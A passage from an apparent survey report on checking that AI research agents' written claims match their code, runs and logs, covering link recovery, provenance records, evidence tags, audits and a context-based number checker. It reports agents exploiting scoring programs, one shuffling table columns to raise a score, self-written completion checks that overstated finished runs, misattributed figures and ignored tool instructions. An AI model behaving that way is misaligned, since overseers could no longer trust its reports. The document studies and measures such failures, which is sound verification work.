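Research on linking issues to commits has produced the largest tests, along with a warning to make them realistic. EALink, a neural method, ranked the right commit first for about 54% of issues when each issue came with 99 wrong commits. Huang and colleagues reproduced that result, then made the test more realistic by including every commit from the year after the issue, which raised the average number of wrong candidates to 1,530 per issue. They also extended the test from six projects to twenty.

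On the harder test, EALink was right for 14.4% of issues. The plain vector space model, an older method that had looked obsolete only because the earlier tests were too easy, was right for 46.6%. A ready-made embedding search reached 61.6%, or 75.0% when GPT-4o reordered its top ten results.

Morgan and colleagues later found that a random forest, a fairly simple classifier, beat GPT-5.1 at reordering the top twenty commits. The random forest ranked a correct commit first for 84% to 95% of issues, depending on the collection. It had learned from each project's past links and could use dates and authors, while GPT-5.1 got only the issue text and the commit messages, so I would not read this as a general failure of language models. The classifier's advantage may shrink for an agent's work, where one author makes all the commits within a few hours.

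A method can rank a correct commit first and still miss others. When the method of Huang and colleagues returns only its top commit, its precision is 75.0%, its recall is 50.8% and its F1 is 58.8%. In *LinkRank*, Kumar, Mondal and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem from 3,103 issues and 7,688 commits in six projects. More than half of the issues needed several commits. Their program picks the best candidate, removes it, rescales the scores of the rest and repeats. Given the number of commits to find, it had an F1 of 74.5%, against 48.4% for the best earlier method. Without that number, it also had to determine when to stop, and its F1 was 68.8%. The relevant figure for a report is 68.8%, since the reader isn't told how many hunks a sentence depends on.

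Release notes are perhaps the closest thing to an agent's report, because they summarise many changes for people who did not make them. Nath and colleagues paired each sentence in the release notes with the title of a candidate issue, commit or pull request (a proposed set of commits with a description), and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes or no to whether the two were related. Each candidate's score was 0.7 times the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) plus 0.3 times its closeness in time, so timing could only change the order of candidates with the same answer. The right pull request ranked first for 73% of sentences, and the right issue for 70%.

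### What distorts the scores

All these figures depend on a list of correct links, and such lists are incomplete. Huang and colleagues took theirs from issue numbers that developers had put in commit messages. If a developer forgot the number, a method that finds the right commit is marked wrong. Incorrect links in such lists seem rarer than missing ones. Morgan and colleagues manually checked 400 links based on issue numbers in commit messages and found 13 wrong ones.

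The eTour requirement about feedback may be another case. Its official list includes the file `IDBVisitBC` but not `DBVisitBC`, which, judging by its name, implements what `IDBVisitBC` declares. GPT-5 proposed both files, and `DBVisitBC` counted as an error.

Links are also less useful when a commit mixes several changes. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) cites studies in which 11% to 40% of commits did so. An extreme example in *Atomizer* (2026) combined bug fixes with new features and changed 131 places across 24 files. A link from S1 to such a commit would count as correct, but the reader would still have to find the warm-up among the other changes.

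The tests also favour tidy projects. Alor and colleagues looked through 128 codebases and chose two with particularly clear and detailed documentation. Nath and colleagues used only popular, mature projects, and only release notes that already had links. Researchers need known answers to test against, so this is hard to avoid. But people who link their work carefully probably describe it carefully too, and recovery is most needed for sentences without links. Zou and colleagues found one project whose commit messages were so brief and repetitive that linked pairs shared no more words than unlinked ones.

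I expect agents' projects to differ from these in ways that both help and hurt recovery. An agent can write a long commit message every time, but it can also put a whole night's work into one commit. None of these studies tested recovery on reports that agents wrote about their own experiments, so the scores are at best a rough guide.

### A related hunk can contradict the sentence

Even a perfect score would not show that an artifact supports a text, because the task is only to find artifacts that belong with it. Hunk C is clearly related to S1, but it removes a warm-up, while S1 describes adding one. Swapping the hunk's old and new lines would give the change that S1 describes, but the cosine would still be 0.77 because both versions contain the same words.

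Prose can misdescribe code even when the link between them is certain, as in a pull request, where the description comes attached to its own diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, applied a scoring rule to 23,247 pull requests by AI agents and flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. The rule compared, for example, the file types in the description with those in the diff. The true rate is uncertain because, on a hand-checked sample, the rule missed 45% of the clear mismatches and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing a change that the diff did not contain.

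An embedding model was almost useless for finding these cases. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8.3% of its alarms on the hand-checked sample were right, for an F1 of 0.15. This makes me doubt the evidence in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. That evidence is an average CodeBERT similarity of 0.94 between the descriptions and the diffs, but in the Unity Catalog test CodeBERT could not separate related from unrelated pairs at all. A high score from such a model may mean only that both texts are about software.

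A language model that reads the hunk can do better if it is asked the right question. Banerjee and colleagues asked whether two artifacts had a traceability link, and in another variant their prompt told the critic to accept code that "implements or references" the requirement. By that standard, a model could understand hunk C perfectly and still answer yes. To test support, the model has to be asked whether the hunk shows that the schedule starts with 500 warm-up steps at the commit in question. Omissions also matter more for this question, because an explanation that leaves out a condition may be enough to justify a link, but the missing condition may make the sentence false.

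Recovery is a reasonable first step for S1 because it can cut hundreds of hunks down to a few, which a person or a verifier can then compare with the sentence. It is less useful for S2, where the difficulty is finding the right run. It is unsuitable for S5 because a list of likely evaluation files with a recall of 80% could leave out the one file that changed, whereas Git can list every file that differs between the first commit and the last.

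## How can an AI system record its sources while it works?

If the agent, or the software around it, saves a link to the hunk behind S1 when the agent writes S1, nobody has to search for that hunk later. A link saved at that moment can also show which file the agent was using. But somebody has to build in the recording before the work starts.

### A vocabulary for histories

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general format for describing where things came from. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, a company, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

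W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) uses the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She can follow the provenance record from the chart to figures grouped by region, and then to a government dataset, checking each step. S2, the claim that run 7 reached 91.4% accuracy, has a similar history. In the drawing below, round brackets mark entities, square brackets mark activities, and arrows point back in time, as they do in W3C's diagrams.

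```
(S2)
  |  was generated by
  v
[writing the report]
  |  used
  v
(run-7.json)
  |  was generated by
  v
[evaluating run 7] -- used --> (test pictures)
  |                -- used --> (code at commit 7be2)
  |  used
  v
(trained classifier)
  |  was generated by
  v
[training run 7]   -- used --> (training pictures)
                   -- used --> (code at commit 7be2)
```

A full record would also associate all three activities with the AI agent and could add that the agent acted on behalf of a researcher.

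This chain doesn't establish that S2 came from `run-7.json`, because the agent probably also opened the other nine result files and some of its own messages while writing the report. PROV has a separate relation, "was derived from", for an entity that influenced another. W3C warns that using one thing while making another is not enough for derivation, since a painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. PROV doesn't specify how to determine whether a derivation took place. A log of every file the agent opened would therefore narrow down the possible sources of S2, but it would not show which of them S2 came from.

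### Letting software insert the number

The origin of a number is certain if the language model never writes the number itself. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, gave models a set of data with named fields and asked them to write a field's name wherever its value should appear. A program then replaced each name with the value. In simplified notation, an agent could write S2 and S3 like this:

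```
Run 7 reached {run_7.accuracy * 100}% accuracy.

Mean accuracy over five seeds rose from
{mean(before.accuracy) * 100}% to
{mean(after.accuracy) * 100}%.
```

The reader sees ordinary sentences and can point at a number to see which field it came from. The model can't mistype 91.4 as 94.1, and if it refers to a field that doesn't exist, the program can print "undefined" instead of a plausible figure. The program also does the arithmetic. On school mathematics problems altered to contain very large numbers, GPT-4 was right 75.0% of the time with symbolic calculations and 64.0% with reasoning in plain text.

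The model can still choose the wrong field. In the classifier example, one of the runs without the warm-up scored 90.1%, which is also the mean of all five. If the model pointed to that single run instead of the mean, S3 would read the same, and a reader who followed the link would find the right number in a file that doesn't support the sentence. The model also generates the words around the fields, so it can write "rose" where accuracy fell. And if the result file contains a wrong accuracy, the software will insert it.

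Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked 20 summaries of basketball games and found that the two models, both now old, chose the right field for 99.8% and 99.5% of references. A simple form of recovery, which searched the finished text for each value in the data, was right for only 35.4% and 46.1%. Basketball statistics are hard to search this way because small numbers like 7 and 12 occur many times in one table.

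When a wrong field gets through, the links may not help people notice it. In a test with 60 participants, the researchers created errors by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most 2. Participants who had the links decided 20% faster whether a summary was correct, but they were no more likely to find the error.

The method has some drawbacks. Its basketball summaries were generally slightly less similar to the human-written ones than ordinary model output was, and in the worst setting 4% of texts contained a reference the program couldn't resolve. A variant in which the model first writes normal prose and then converts it kept the quality closer to normal but had to generate about twice as much text.

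### Evidence tags in ScientistOne

Symbolic references suit numbers in structured files, but much of a report consists of other claims. ScientistOne, a Google system that reads the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper, records sources for several kinds of claims. It is based on a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires a recorded chain from every claim to a source (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026, *ScientistOne*). Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), divides this requirement into completeness, meaning every claim has a chain, and correctness, meaning the chain supports the claim.

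The standard covers four types of claims, and most of the classifier report fits them:

| Type | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The cited work exists and matches its description | None in the report |
| Numerical | A recorded output, such as a line in a log | S2 |
| Methodological | The code that implements the method | S1 |
| Conclusion | Other claims, plus reasoning that someone can check | S3, S4 |

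Meng and colleagues don't present the list as exhaustive. S5, the claim that no evaluation code changed, has no obvious place in it.

Before it writes anything, ScientistOne collects papers through Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature, and reads up to 100 of them in full. It then tries several solutions in parallel, and a fixed evaluation program scores each one. The writing has six steps:

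1. **Conceive.** A language model drafts the argument of the paper. It gives every factual claim an evidence tag, which names a log line, an entry in a score file, a reference or the result of a test with one part removed.
2. **Ground.** An ordinary program checks the tags. Each artifact must exist, and the main score must match that of the best run. The program labels each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported.
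3. **Critic.** A language model looks for problems that fixed rules miss, such as contradictions, exaggeration and unfair comparisons.
4. **Resolve.** A language model rewrites the draft to deal with both sets of problems, and drops or softens claims that lack support. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for at most two rounds, and abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
5. **Compose.** The system writes the paper section by section and tags each sentence that contains a number or a citation.
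6. **Claim Verifier.** Because rewording can introduce new errors, the system checks each claim in the finished draft against its tag. A model then corrects or removes the claims that fail.

The verifier treats each type of claim differently. For a citation, a language model judges whether the abstract of the cited paper supports the sentence. For a method, the verifier measures how much the sentence's wording overlaps with the tagged part of the experiment log. This method check is weaker than the standard, which calls for the code. The agent that developed the solution also keeps the log.

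To check a number, the verifier compares it with the tagged log line and up to three lines on either side, and accepts a difference of up to 5%. That tolerance would be far too loose for the classifier report, where all ten accuracies lie between 89.8% and 91.7%, so the verifier would accept any of them for any run. It would also accept S3 with its two means swapped, unless another step detected that the swapped means showed a decrease in accuracy.

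Across 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 to the log. Most of the other 12 were extraction errors, such as reading "80GB GPU" as an experimental result, and at most four were real mismatches. Given the tolerance, this is good evidence that the numbers came from near the tagged lines, but weaker evidence that each one is exactly right.

ScientistOne deletes all the evidence tags from the paper as its last step. The system has a source on file for every number, but someone reading only the paper can't see it. Unless the tagged draft comes with the paper, a reader who doubts a number has to search the logs for the source that the tag had identified. The reader also can't see how loosely a claim matched its source. ScientistOne could instead turn the tags into links or footnotes. Reports by Kosmos, another AI research system, keep a citation for each statement.

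### An audit of 75 papers

To compare ScientistOne with other systems, Meng and colleagues had five systems write three papers on each of five computing problems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud providers. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit applied four checks to the resulting 75 papers:

- **Scores.** The researchers ran the submitted code again and compared the result with the score in the paper. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more if the score varied between runs. They left out one of the five problems because its score depends on the speed of the computer.
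- **Rules.** Five language-model judgments decided by majority whether the code broke the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program.
- **References.** A program searched academic databases for each entry in the bibliography.
- **Method.** Language-model judges decided, again by majority, whether the method section described the submitted code.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers breaking the rules | References not found | Method matches code |
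|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The other four systems ranged from 42% to 92% on scores, 0% to 67% on broken rules, 0% to 21% on missing references, and 20% to 80% on methods.

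A recorded link should make several of the failures easier to catch. For four of AI-Scientist v2's seven wrong scores, the model writing the paper had taken a real score from a different version of the code. In one case, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, a result from a test with part of the method removed. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its papers in separate stages, and the writing stage gets no information about how the program works. Its papers often described an algorithm that the code didn't contain.

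The same researchers designed the standard, the audit and the winning system, and adapted the other four systems to the test problems. They acknowledge that this affected some of the results. They advise against comparing AI-Scientist v2 on rules and methods, because it was built for a different kind of task and because, in all 15 runs, their procedure for choosing its final program selected a different algorithm from the one described to the paper-writing model. For AutoResearchClaw, 5 of the 15 programs crashed when rerun because they needed helper files that were no longer there. Its three missing references were all the same entry, which gave a real paper the wrong title.

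ScientistOne's own results also look slightly better than they should. One of its programs shuffles the columns of a table to raise its score, and the same trick counted as a violation for AI-Researcher. Only one of the five judgments flagged it, so the paper passed. In the paper that failed the method check, ScientistOne described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. That claim had passed through every step of the writing process.

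People reviewed everything that the first three checks flagged, but nobody measured how many problems the checks missed. The reference check tests only whether a work exists. ScientistOne's perfect result on it is probably due more to retrieving references from a database than to the tags, since AI-Scientist v2 also retrieves its references and none of the 159 were missing. Because the audit compares whole systems, it can't show how much the evidence tags contributed to the other results.

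### Keeping claims matched to changing work

An agent may also change its method halfway through a project and then describe the original plan. XCIENTIST, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, came close to doing this. It was meant to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding a correction to the model's predictions, but the first version it built replaced the model and did worse. Reporting that result as a test of the correction would have been wrong, because XCIENTIST hadn't tested the correction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call an unresolved mismatch of this kind "claim drift" in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. A change of plan doesn't count as drift if the agent documents it and updates the claims.

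XCIENTIST divides each idea into components and records a source and a proposed test for each. A "validation contract" lists the required inputs, outputs and checks before each stage begins. One program does the work and a separate one inspects the files. The agent's own summary of its progress can't satisfy the contract. If the warm-up were one of the components, the contract would require a way to switch it off, and the system could support S4 only after a matching set of runs without the warm-up.

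To measure drift, Wang and colleagues had a language model extract the main claims from the records of XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. They tested three relations: whether a cited source supports the idea, whether the code implements the idea, and whether the experiments support the claim. For each relation, they calculated:

```
             confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims
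drift rate = ------------------------------------------
                claims that require the relation
```

XCIENTIST's rates were between 3.6% and 16.7%. Those of the other systems were between 10.0% and 100%, and XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of task and relation. The name of the measure is misleading, however, because a claim counts as drift if the auditor simply can't find the evidence. Adding up the published counts over all nine combinations shows how much this matters:

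| System | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 |

(A claim that requires two relations counts twice.) EvoScientist and XCIENTIST had about the same share of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%, but half of EvoScientist's claims were unverifiable. XCIENTIST's main advantage was therefore that someone could check its claims. This benefit is real but unsurprising, because the other systems were not designed to keep the records that this audit checked for.

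### Giving each claim its own record

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proposed a common format for such records in August 2026. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) criticise existing logs for being organised around calls to models and tools. Such a log can show that an agent called a model 800 times, but not which claims resulted or what supports them.

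In this format, a claim is an artifact with its own identifier, like a dataset or a version of the code. Suppose a draft credits a new method with 4.2 percentage points of extra accuracy, while the log of the experiment supports only a smaller figure. The trace would contain separate records for the log, the draft, and the step that extracted the claim from the draft. The claim's record would list the row and value it relies on. A checker would then add a verdict of "unsupported", with the claimed value and the value in the log. A reviewer could retrieve all unsupported claims in the final draft without reading the transcript.

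The trace is append-only, so a later verdict can contradict an earlier one without erasing it. Each verdict includes the version of the checker that produced it. Every claim in the final report must have a link to its evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. Yin and colleagues also separate where a sentence came from and what supports it, because a sentence can come from an earlier draft without having any support in the data. The records can be exported to PROV, but PROV needs extra fields to describe how evidence supports a claim.

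The proposal specifies what a checker should record, but Yin and colleagues didn't build or test one. They suggest testing whether independent auditors can find the evidence for each claim, and whether reviewers who have the trace find unsupported claims sooner. They accept that the format is useful only if it saves reviewers work "rather than adding another artifact reviewers ignore". They leave open how finely to divide the work, since a record for every temporary file would make the important ones hard to find.

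### Recording compared with recovery

Recording sources takes extra work for every claim, including the many that nobody will question. ScientistOne needs several extra rounds of model calls per paper, and XCIENTIST needs a contract and an inspection for each stage. Recovering sources afterwards takes work only for the sentences a reader doubts, but each one may require a lot of effort.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a thorough search can make up for much of the missing documentation, even in records that weren't designed for it, as long as the files still exist. They gave the unverifiable claims to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with web access and a wider search for evidence. It settled 147 of the 172 claims from the three comparison systems, finding support for 113 and a mismatch for 34. Of XCIENTIST's 26 claims, it found support for 22 and a mismatch for one. The verdicts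 are less certain. When people reviewed 20 selected claims from the study, they changed six labels, all to "supported", partly because they found files that the automated audit hadn't covered.

Recording sources during the work can preserve evidence that can't be recovered later, such as failed runs that the agent would otherwise delete. A complete trace would also show any runs that the agent left out to improve its averages. But a recording system covers only the kinds of claims its designers anticipated. ScientistOne's verifier often let through vague praise such as "near-optimal", which has no number to compare with a log.

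Recording also depends on the agent's cooperation. In the 75-paper audit, DeepScientist was instructed to look up references with search tools, which were available to it. It used them in none of its 15 runs and wrote every reference from memory, which is why 42 of them were missing. Even an evidence tag can be a post-rationalization if the model writes it. It is safer for the surrounding software to record sources, either by inserting values itself or by saving each result file before the agent can edit it. A reader can also search for a claim's source independently and compare the result with the recorded link.

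It is too late to record sources for reports that already exist, so their readers depend on whatever files the agent left behind. Some programs can check the reported numbers against these files without any change to the agent.

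## How can a reported number be matched to the run that produced it?

Suppose the agent gets S3 slightly wrong and writes that mean accuracy over five seeds rose from 90.1% to 91.4%. The true mean is 91.2%, and 91.4% is the accuracy of run 7 alone. A program that searches the agent's folder for 91.4 will find it in `run-7.json` and report no error. To catch the error, a program has to identify which result the sentence describes and check the figure against that result.

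### Checking a paper against itself

Programs that check papers for wrong numbers existed before AI agents. Outsiders often can't get the raw data behind a published study, so these programs only test whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used a program called statcheck to check 258,105 p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. It can be calculated from a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which psychology papers usually print beside it. The program turns an article into plain text, looks for results in the field's standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

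Statcheck also allows for rounding. It accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" even though the recalculated p-value is .055, because a t-value printed as 2.0 could be as high as 2.05, which gives a p-value of .0498. Half of the papers with such tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and in one in eight the error may have changed the conclusion. In a comparison with a hand search, statcheck read only 67.5% of the results, mainly because it skips tables and unusual formats. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck caught more than 83% of errors (its sensitivity) and accepted more than 96% of correct results (its specificity).

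The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers introduced in 2017, checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the given sample size. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean can be 174/25 = 6.96 or 175/25 = 7.00, but not 6.98.

GRIM is of little use in large samples, because with 100 people or more, almost any mean with two decimal places is possible. A mean can also fail the test because the checker made a mistake. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in which a critic treated each participant's score as a single rating and found impossible means. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible.

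Accuracy is also an average of whole numbers, since each test picture counts as 1 or 0. If the agent had reported using 500 test pictures, GRIM would show that an accuracy of 90.1% was impossible, because 450 correct pictures give 90.0% and 451 give 90.2%. But the wrong mean in S3 would pass this test, since five accuracies that add up to 457.0 have a mean of 91.4. The reported numbers are consistent with each other, so the error can only be found by checking the files.

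### What goes wrong in agents' papers

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which 114 of 135 submissions failed an integrity check, comes with its agents' working folders. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions each follow-up had to meet. The agents had no time limit and were told that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

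GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times against a list of specific questions. To pass the integrity gate, a submission had to pass every integrity question in at least three of the four rounds. Only 21 passed, eleven by GPT-6 Astra itself, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. None of the 135 met all of the scientists' conditions.

Checks that the agents wrote for themselves were often too weak. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments covered only one. The model then based its completion check on that program's list of runs instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient checking like this in 58.

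For *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the judge's answers to see which integrity questions the submissions had failed.

| What the question tests | Share failed |
|---|---|
| Whether the code matches the paper | 52% |
| Whether the numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| Whether the paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Whether the agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
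| Whether the agent ran what it says it ran | 26% |
| Whether the paper reports baseline results honestly | 8% |
| Whether the paper reports results selectively | 5% |
| Whether the code contains hard-coded results | 1% |
| Whether the agent used outside code | 1% |

Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds where the agent had run nine. Signs of outright cheating were rare, but the judge may have missed some because discarded runs are easy to overlook.

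### How much the judge matters

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful contestant, so a second judge is a useful check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same questions. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

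Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, possibly because it favours its own company's models, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so their disagreement may not be due to the models alone.

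Chance probably explains some of the eight disagreements, though it's less likely to explain why seven of them went the same way. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the disagreements were not just noise, because Opus 5.5 gave nearly the same answers when it regraded submissions, but it regraded only four. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, both models graded 52 submissions four times each. Opus 5.5 reached the same integrity decision all four times for 69.2% of them, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

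No person settled the disputed verdicts, so it isn't clear which judge was closer to the truth. Lee and colleagues compared the official grading with the scientists' opinions of some of the papers. The two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal, but the scientists weren't asked to check the papers' numbers against the files.

### Matching a number by its context

Yin and colleagues had proposed comparing a paper's numbers with its logs but had not built a checker. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that contains no language model, so it can check individual numbers without relying on a judge. It works in five steps, using the files that agents already leave behind.

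1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper's source text. It skips whole numbers because most are counts or years. It also saves each number's context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It lists every number in the result files and logs, along with the words in its label and file path. It leaves out code and the agent's own notes. An early version accidentally included copies of the paper itself, so a number could serve as its own evidence.
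3. It looks for entries that equal the reported number after rounding. A reported 8.04% matches 0.0804, for example. This is much stricter than the 5% tolerance that Meng and colleagues used in ScientistOne. The program ignores matches in bulk data, such as a table with more than 200 rows, because a paper's results rarely come from there.
4. It scores how well the words around each matching entry fit the words around the claim.
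5. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, called decoys, to see whether wrong values would score just as well.

If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words around the entry, the score is:

```
                number of words in both C and E
score = -----------------------------------------------
         √(number of words in C or E) × √(number in C)
```

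The score is 1 when the two sets are the same and 0 when they share no words. Long, generic labels score lower because they add many words to the denominator. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. It marks a number "unattributed" if the number has a match but fails either condition, and "untraced" if it has no match.

In one physics paper, an agent wrote that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one, `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a value of 0.87487, scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program left the number unattributed. People who checked both numbers by hand agreed with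 the program.

The same procedure can be applied to the classifier report. For simplicity, each sentence is its own context, small words and other figures are left out, and a run's number counts as a word. S2 then has four words (run, 7, reached, accuracy), and S3 has five (mean, accuracy, five, seeds, rose). The accuracy entry in `run-7.json` has three (run, 7, accuracy).

| Sentence | Best match | Score | Decoys that score as high | Verdict |
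|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 7 reached 91.4% | `run-7.json` | 3 / (√4 × √4) = 0.75 | 0 of 10 | Certified |
| The mean rose to 91.4% (wrong) | `run-7.json` | 1 / (√7 × √5) = 0.17 | 3 of 10 | Unattributed |
| The mean rose to 91.2% (right) | None | – | – | Untraced |

The wrong mean passes the 0.12 threshold because the sentence and the file share the word "accuracy". The decoys, which run from 90.4 to 92.4 in steps of 0.2 but leave out 91.4 itself, reveal the error. Three of them (90.4, 90.8 and 91.0) are the accuracies of other runs. Those runs' files fit a sentence about a mean as well as run 7's file does, so nothing connects the sentence to run 7 specifically.

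The program would not certify the correct mean either, because no file contains it. If the agent had saved a `summary.json` file with an entry labelled `mean_accuracy`, the score would be 2 / (√6 × √5) = 0.37 and the program would certify 91.2%.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Two people labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, without seeing the program's verdicts, to check how often it was right. Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of the results, 158 were traceable, 47 had the "wrong source" (the value appeared in the files only as something else), and 6 had no source. So 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

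| Reported in the paper | What the value was in the files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for a new method | A standard deviation from a different test |
| Score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's score |
| Mean error over three seeds | One seed's error, or a different error measure |
| Error of 0.144 for a control | The error of a different version of the model |
| Cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
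| Result of 0.1000 | A setting |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers instead of inventing them, but the count of "wrong source" labels alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems. When they shifted each number in part of the sample by seven units in its last decimal place, which made it certainly wrong, 88% of the shifted numbers still occurred somewhere in the agent's files. An invented number of about the right size would probably have had a match too, and the annotators could have labelled it "wrong source". Some individual cases are more convincing. A baseline's score of 0.99920 is unlikely to match the proposed method's reported 0.9992 by accident, although a timer reading of 1.57 could easily match a reported number by accident.

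Of the six numbers without a source, some were quoted from earlier papers, and others seem to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. The missing sources therefore don't prove fabrication.

The labels have some weaknesses. Both annotators co-wrote the study, and all the submissions come from one benchmark. The annotators agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. That figure includes four labels that the first annotator changed after an AI-assisted review found that they broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in each case. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the original labels may have been slightly too generous to the agents.

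### How well each method works

Searching for the value is almost useless as a test, because it accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. The context checker certified 85 numbers, 78 of them correctly, but it found only about a third of the traceable numbers after correction for the sampling.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier. It saw the number in its context, the three best matches from the files and the annotators' written guide. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them with the wrong source. The checker accepted 7 of the 53. The methods can be compared directly on 129 numbers that played no part in tuning any of them, of which 94 were traceable:

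| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Context checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The checker finds more than a third here because the table's figures aren't corrected for the extra certified numbers in the sample. Accepting a number only when both methods agree removes nearly all the errors. But the two methods are not fully independent, because the checker's search selected the matches given to Opus 5.5.

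Replacing the shared-word score with embeddings made the checker worse, as it certified 21 numbers instead of 57 at a similar precision. The meaning of a label in a result file often depends on an exact fragment such as "std", which distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean, and a model trained on ordinary text tends to miss such distinctions.

The two conditions for certifying a number catch different errors. Among the labelled numbers, the context score alone was right in 95 of 103 cases, so adding the decoy test didn't make the approvals more accurate, and it made the checker miss more traceable numbers. But the checker certified only 1.3% of the deliberately shifted numbers with the decoy test, and would have certified 18.9% without it. The decoy test therefore matters if an agent invents a number or mixes up similar runs as in S3.

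Most of the numbers that the checker did not certify were traceable (57% in one part of the sample and 72% in the other). In some cases the sentence reported several results at once, which reduced the word overlap. In others, a log line or a vague label scored higher than the right entry. Treating "not certified" as "false" would therefore be wrong more often than right. It makes more sense to accept what the checker certifies and have a person examine the rest, perhaps starting with the numbers that a language model also rejects.

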